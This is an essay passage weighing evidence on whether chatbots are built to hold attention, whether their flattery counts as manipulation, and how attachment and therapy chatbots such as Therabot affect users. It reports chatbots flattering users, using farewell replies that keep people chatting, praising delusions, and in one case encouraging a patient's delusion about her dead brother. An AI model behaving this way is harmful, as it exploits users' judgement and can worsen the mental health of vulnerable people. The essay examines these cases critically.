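Two prominent clinicians have no doubt that chatbots are deliberately designed to hold users' attention. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, in *Warning* (2025), writes that chatbots give their "highest priority" to user engagement and that companies are rewarded for usage rather than for safe or effective therapy. Frances led the task force for an earlier edition of the DSM, which Greenberg has criticized, so the complaint is not confined to psychiatry's critics. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Scientific American that developers code chatbots to validate users unconditionally because the business model is to keep people on the platform as long as possible.

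Both describe a real incentive, but neither offers a company document or a measurement to show that developers act on it as they describe. Frances acknowledges that his opinions rest mostly on intuition and experience.

OpenAI denies the charge. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it is not trying to hold people's attention and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But in the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul".

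The denial and the admission are compatible, because time spent and return visits are different measures. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no more money by chatting for three hours than for ten minutes, and the longer chat costs more to run. The company loses the fee only if that person stops finding the product worth paying for. An app funded by advertising benefits more directly from each extra minute. So Wright's phrase "as long as possible" fits an advertising business better than a subscription one, and OpenAI could be sincere in saying it doesn't seek more of people's time while still caring a great deal about whether they come back.

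Return visits are also an unreliable measure of a chatbot's usefulness. OpenAI treats them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and often they must be. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that had made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. A company that tracked only return visits would have counted this as an improvement. To tell a helpful chatbot from a flattering one, it would need another measure, such as whether users are glad of the advice a month later. OpenAI says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness.

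Users can also push a company towards warmth. The journalist Alex Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, people missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back. OpenAI had already dropped the sycophantic April update by then, and people may have preferred the older model for many reasons. Still, their reaction suggests that user attachment could make it harder for a company to make its chatbot less ingratiating.

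This evidence indicates that OpenAI treats use as one measure of success. Frances and Wright go further and say that use comes first. They may be right, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Does manipulation need intent?

Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. People disagree about whether it also takes a manipulator who means to do it.

There is a good case that manipulation requires intent. It is something one person does to another, and the word implies blame. The smell of a bakery can overcome a dieter's better judgement, but it would be odd to say that the smell had manipulated him unless the baker had deliberately fanned it into the street. If every influence that bypasses judgement counted as manipulation, the accusation would lose most of its force.

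However, some people sulk to get their way without ever having planned it. They learned as children that it worked, and their families are right to call them manipulative. Preference training is similar, since it strengthens whatever earned a good rating and needs no understanding of why. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" exploits a user's curiosity in the same way whether a designer wrote it or training produced it. Consumer protection can also focus on effects rather than motives. The US Federal Trade Commission's definition of dark patterns, quoted by De Freitas and colleagues, covers design that obscures, subverts or impairs people's autonomy.

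If manipulation requires intent, Greenberg has not made his case against OpenAI. The three wishes aren't evidence of the company's intent, because they came from Casper, and the GPT-4o episode looks more like carelessness than design. That leaves him with the weaker complaint that OpenAI profits from flattery nobody planned.

If manipulation doesn't require intent, Greenberg doesn't have to prove what anyone intended, but he does have to show that the influence bypasses people's judgement. The farewell replies fairly clearly do, since people stayed while repeating that they wanted to go. Sycophantic advice plausibly does too, particularly because participants described it as objective and fair. This is much harder to show for ordinary warmth. A kind reply may comfort a bereaved person without bypassing her judgement, and being absorbed by a conversation, as Greenberg was, is not in itself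 a sign that one's judgement has failed, since novels absorb people too.

A middle position seems the most reasonable for judging companies. A firm that makes a manipulative product by accident hasn't manipulated anyone on purpose. But if it learns of the effect and leaves the product unchanged because the effect is profitable, it has in practice chosen that effect. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In early August it said that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and that same month it restored the model because users wanted it. Restoring it was not necessarily wrong, since withdrawing something people rely on can also hurt them. But OpenAI can no longer claim to be surprised by such effects. Greenberg could fairly ask what it has measured since then and what it did about the results, without knowing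 what its engineers originally intended.

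## Attachment, companionship and therapy

A bond with a chatbot is plainly one-sided, but that doesn't show that it harms the user. People become attached to other things that cannot care about them, and often come to no harm.

### A diary, a dead parent and a companion chatbot

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness or comfort from another and would be distressed to lose it. It is different from frequent use. An accountant might ask ChatGPT forty questions a day and switch to a rival tomorrow without regret, while a widower who chats with a companion for ten minutes at bedtime might grieve if it disappeared. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI and found that heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being.

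A woman who has kept a diary since she was twelve might turn to it when she is upset and be distraught if it burned. Hardly anyone would say that this attachment has harmed her, even though the diary has never cared about her. The diary also never tells her that she was right to quarrel with her sister.

A man who talks to his dead father in the car also has a bond that is now one-sided, but it grew out of decades in which each could affect the other. His memories limit what he can imagine his father saying. He may know, for example, that his father would have disapproved. The habit would become worrying if he stopped seeing his living friends or came to believe that his father was answering.

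A companion chatbot answers its user, usually agreeably, and the company that runs it can alter or withdraw it at any time. These features can hurt people, but they are separate from the chatbot's lack of reciprocity. A devoted human friend who always took the user's side could do some of the same damage.

Greenberg's defenders could reply that chatbots are agreeable because the relationship isn't reciprocal. A friend objects because she is bored, hurt or worried, and a chatbot is not known to be any of these. Aisha Holder, a psychologist at Columbia University, makes a related point in Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026). She thinks people grow by confiding in each other and risking that the listener will laugh or lose patience, a risk they don't take with a chatbot. This is a good reason to expect harm if chatbots replace people, but a much weaker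 one if people use them as an addition, like a diary.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot that they were randomly assigned to use through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They were also randomly assigned to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version of the paper, released in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some effects of the assigned conditions, so summaries based on it are out of date.

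People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. This is the trial's most widely repeated finding, but it is only a correlation, because the trial didn't randomly assign people to heavy or light use. Someone having a lonely month may have chatted more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of chatting is better or worse than none.

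Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing attachment itself. They altered the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and either emotional or political topics. Each participant was asked to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because everyone had the same schedule, differences in results between versions reflect the chatbot's manner rather than how often people used it.

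| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health | No detectable difference |

Warmth increased attachment, and moderate warmth increased it most. Attachment also lasted longer than people's enjoyment. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependency, though it is a pattern in questionnaire answers and not a diagnosis. They estimate that a warm chatbot produces one additional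 case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

The lack of an effect on health is informative because any average difference in emotional health, good or bad, was probably smaller than 0.05 of a standard deviation. For most people, then, a month of attachment to a chatbot did no measurable harm or good. Emotional conversations left people in slightly worse emotional health than political ones did (0.06 of a standard deviation). But compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were better off. That comparison was not randomised. If it is right, people who discussed their feelings mostly missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

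A smaller trial had similar results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks and found that the chatbot had no overall effect on their social health.

### Does loneliness come first?

A month may be too short for a chatbot to displace friends. The longer studies last a year, but they follow people who choose how much to chat.

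Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they repeated the survey to make four rounds over the year, so they could check which change came first. People who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. The second result depended on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonely, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was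 exploratory.

Knowing the order of events also doesn't rule out a common cause. A divorce could lead someone to start using a chatbot in March and leave him even lonelier by July, when the friends he shared with his wife have stopped calling.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those with stronger engagement at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The link is small, accounting for a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations for someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense. The study measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use, so the results could mean either that chatbots were displacing friends or that people chatted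 more because they had already lost touch with their friends.

Dunn and other colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student chosen at random, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the students in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. It also cites another study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, and about as much as a human stranger. The two experiments leave it uncertain whether a chatbot relieves loneliness better than a journal, but neither suggests that using a chatbot for company made people lonelier.

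### Therabot

The usual alternative to a therapy chatbot may be no treatment at all. In an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, Frances cites a World Health Organization estimate that a billion people need mental health help and a million clinicians are available, or one for every thousand people who need help. National Elf Service's research summary *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the head of one British mental health trust told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy exceeded a year. The summary also describes the Therabot trial in detail.

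Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and trained it on dialogues that experts had selected. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot in 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

After four weeks, depression scores on a standard questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. The average user improved by more than the five points that count as clinically meaningful, but the benefit over waiting was smaller, at 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation at four weeks. Users rated their working relationship with the program about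 as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

The Therabot trial is the best evidence that a one-sided relationship can help people who are ill. But everyone knew who was getting treatment, about a quarter of participants were receiving other care, and the comparison group was on a waiting list. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or even a good workbook.

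Staff also read the chatbot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent about 260 messages each, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand messages, or about once for every four users. At that rate, a million users would need more than 260,000 interventions, so a company could not copy the trial's safeguards cheaply. The trial's results also do not show that ordinary companion chatbots work as therapy. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), write that developers have neither trained nor evaluated such chatbots for treating clinical symptoms.

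### What a human therapist adds

Therapists who doubt chatbots often begin by objecting that chatbots don't challenge people the way another person would. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026), the empathy researcher Anat Perry says that people sometimes need a friend to tell them to get out of bed, or that they owe someone an apology. Challenging people is probably the easiest human advantage for a chatbot to imitate, since a user can ask it to argue back.

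Frustration is harder for a chatbot to supply. A therapist's hour ends, and a client who is upset on Friday may have to wait until Wednesday. Holder thinks that people who reach for their phones at every difficulty miss the chance to sit with distress and find their own way through it. A chatbot that is available all night removes that chance unless the user sets limits. But a five-day wait doesn't help someone in real danger.

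A therapist is also responsible for noticing danger and acting on it, but people hide things from therapists. Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, says in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) that people often tell chatbots what they can't tell anyone else because they fear judgement. Someone may therefore disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to their therapist, who has a duty to act.

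The case for reciprocity in therapy is strongest when treatment works through the relationship between therapist and client. Suppose a client arrives late and is sure that the therapist is furious. The therapist can ask why, and can also say truthfully that he was worried or a little annoyed. The client can then discover that annoyance doesn't end the relationship. A chatbot can discuss the client's expectations, but it isn't known to have a reaction of its own for the client to compare them with. This argument applies less to Therabot, which used a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, because that approach relies more on teaching people to handle their thoughts and habits.

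These reasons come from clinical experience, and the Therabot trial did not test them because nobody in it was assigned to a human therapist. Clinical experience also varies, and the psychologist Harvey Lieberman has given a favourable account of using ChatGPT himself. But his account, like Greenberg's, is little evidence of how a frightened nineteen-year-old with no training would fare.

### Delusions

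Averages can hide the worst outcomes, which may be concentrated in a minority of users. Researchers at Columbia wrote messages showing clear signs of delusional thinking and sent them to several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Columbia Magazine reports that about half of the replies were appropriate, while the rest often praised the delusion or helped the user act on it. Free versions did worst. When one message described a woman convinced that a clone had replaced her husband, ChatGPT offered to help her find clues and expose him.

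The tests examined only what chatbots write, so they don't show how it affects the people who read it. The Columbia researchers have no reason to think that chatbot use alone causes psychosis and suspect that reported breakdowns involve people who were already close to serious illness.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe one such patient, Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis and a good understanding of how language models work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric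 hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication.

Her bond with her brother had not made her ill in the three years since his death. The new element was a chatbot that answered her. But she was also taking a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later, after her medication had changed and she had again slept badly, the delusions returned, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her chat logs that the chatbot helped the first delusions form, but allow that it may have contributed less than her other risk factors. A single case can't show how often this happens, but this one shows that technical knowledge, like Greenberg's wariness, doesn't reliably protect people.

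### Turkle and Frances

Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT who has long studied people's relationships with machines, objects to the pretence of a relationship. Her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, draws on conversations with people who use chatbots as confidants, therapists, carers and lovers. Cooperman (2026), in an essay also called *Artificial Intimacy*, reports that Turkle calls it a deception whenever a program says "I". In a podcast interview summarised in MIT News' *ChatGPT Doesn't Love You*, she describes an emergency in which chatbots undermine empathy and the capacity for relationships with other people.

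Frances also thinks that chatbots fake empathy, but he accepts that for some people "the performance is enough". He wants therapists to bring chatbots into treatment as assistants, with instructions written for each patient, because many patients already consult them in secret. Until chatbots are much safer, he would keep them away from people with severe mental illness, chronic isolation, dementia or addictive tendencies.

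A chatbot that reliably handled a crisis would therefore remove much of Frances's objection, but Turkle might consider it worse, because more people would accept it as a companion. So far, the trials fit Frances's view better, because Therabot helped people and a month with a warm chatbot did not measurably damage the average person's social life. But Turkle's claim is about what people come to expect of each other over years, and no trial has lasted nearly long enough to test it. Kirk and colleagues did find that after a month with a warm chatbot, people were more inclined to see it as a friend and to believe that AI can be conscious, which is the kind of change Turkle fears.

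### Using a chatbot as a therapist or companion

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, published in June 2026, states that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified professional. The association advises people who use chatbots anyway to check mental health information with a practitioner, ask for strategies that research supports, and tell the chatbot to challenge their thinking. It also advises them to limit their use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, work, hobbies or time with other people.

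The association also surveyed 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, 36% had seen some dependency and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not patients, and only a small fraction of those invited replied, so they don't show how common each outcome is. They do suggest that clinicians see both help and harm.

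The advice about limits has the most support from the studies of loneliness, although the right limit depends less on minutes than on whether the chatbot replaces, for example, television or a phone call with a sister. Some uses lead to more contact with people. In another of Dunn's experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to then have it with the person concerned.

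Anyone who is also seeing a therapist has good reason to mention the chatbot, and Michigan Public recommends that therapists make this easier by asking about it without judgement. Frances warns that a court can demand records of chatbot conversations, which lack the legal protection of conversations with a therapist. The evidence supports a firmer rule that someone who is suicidal, losing touch with reality or going without sleep needs a human being who can act, even if the chatbot is easier to talk to.
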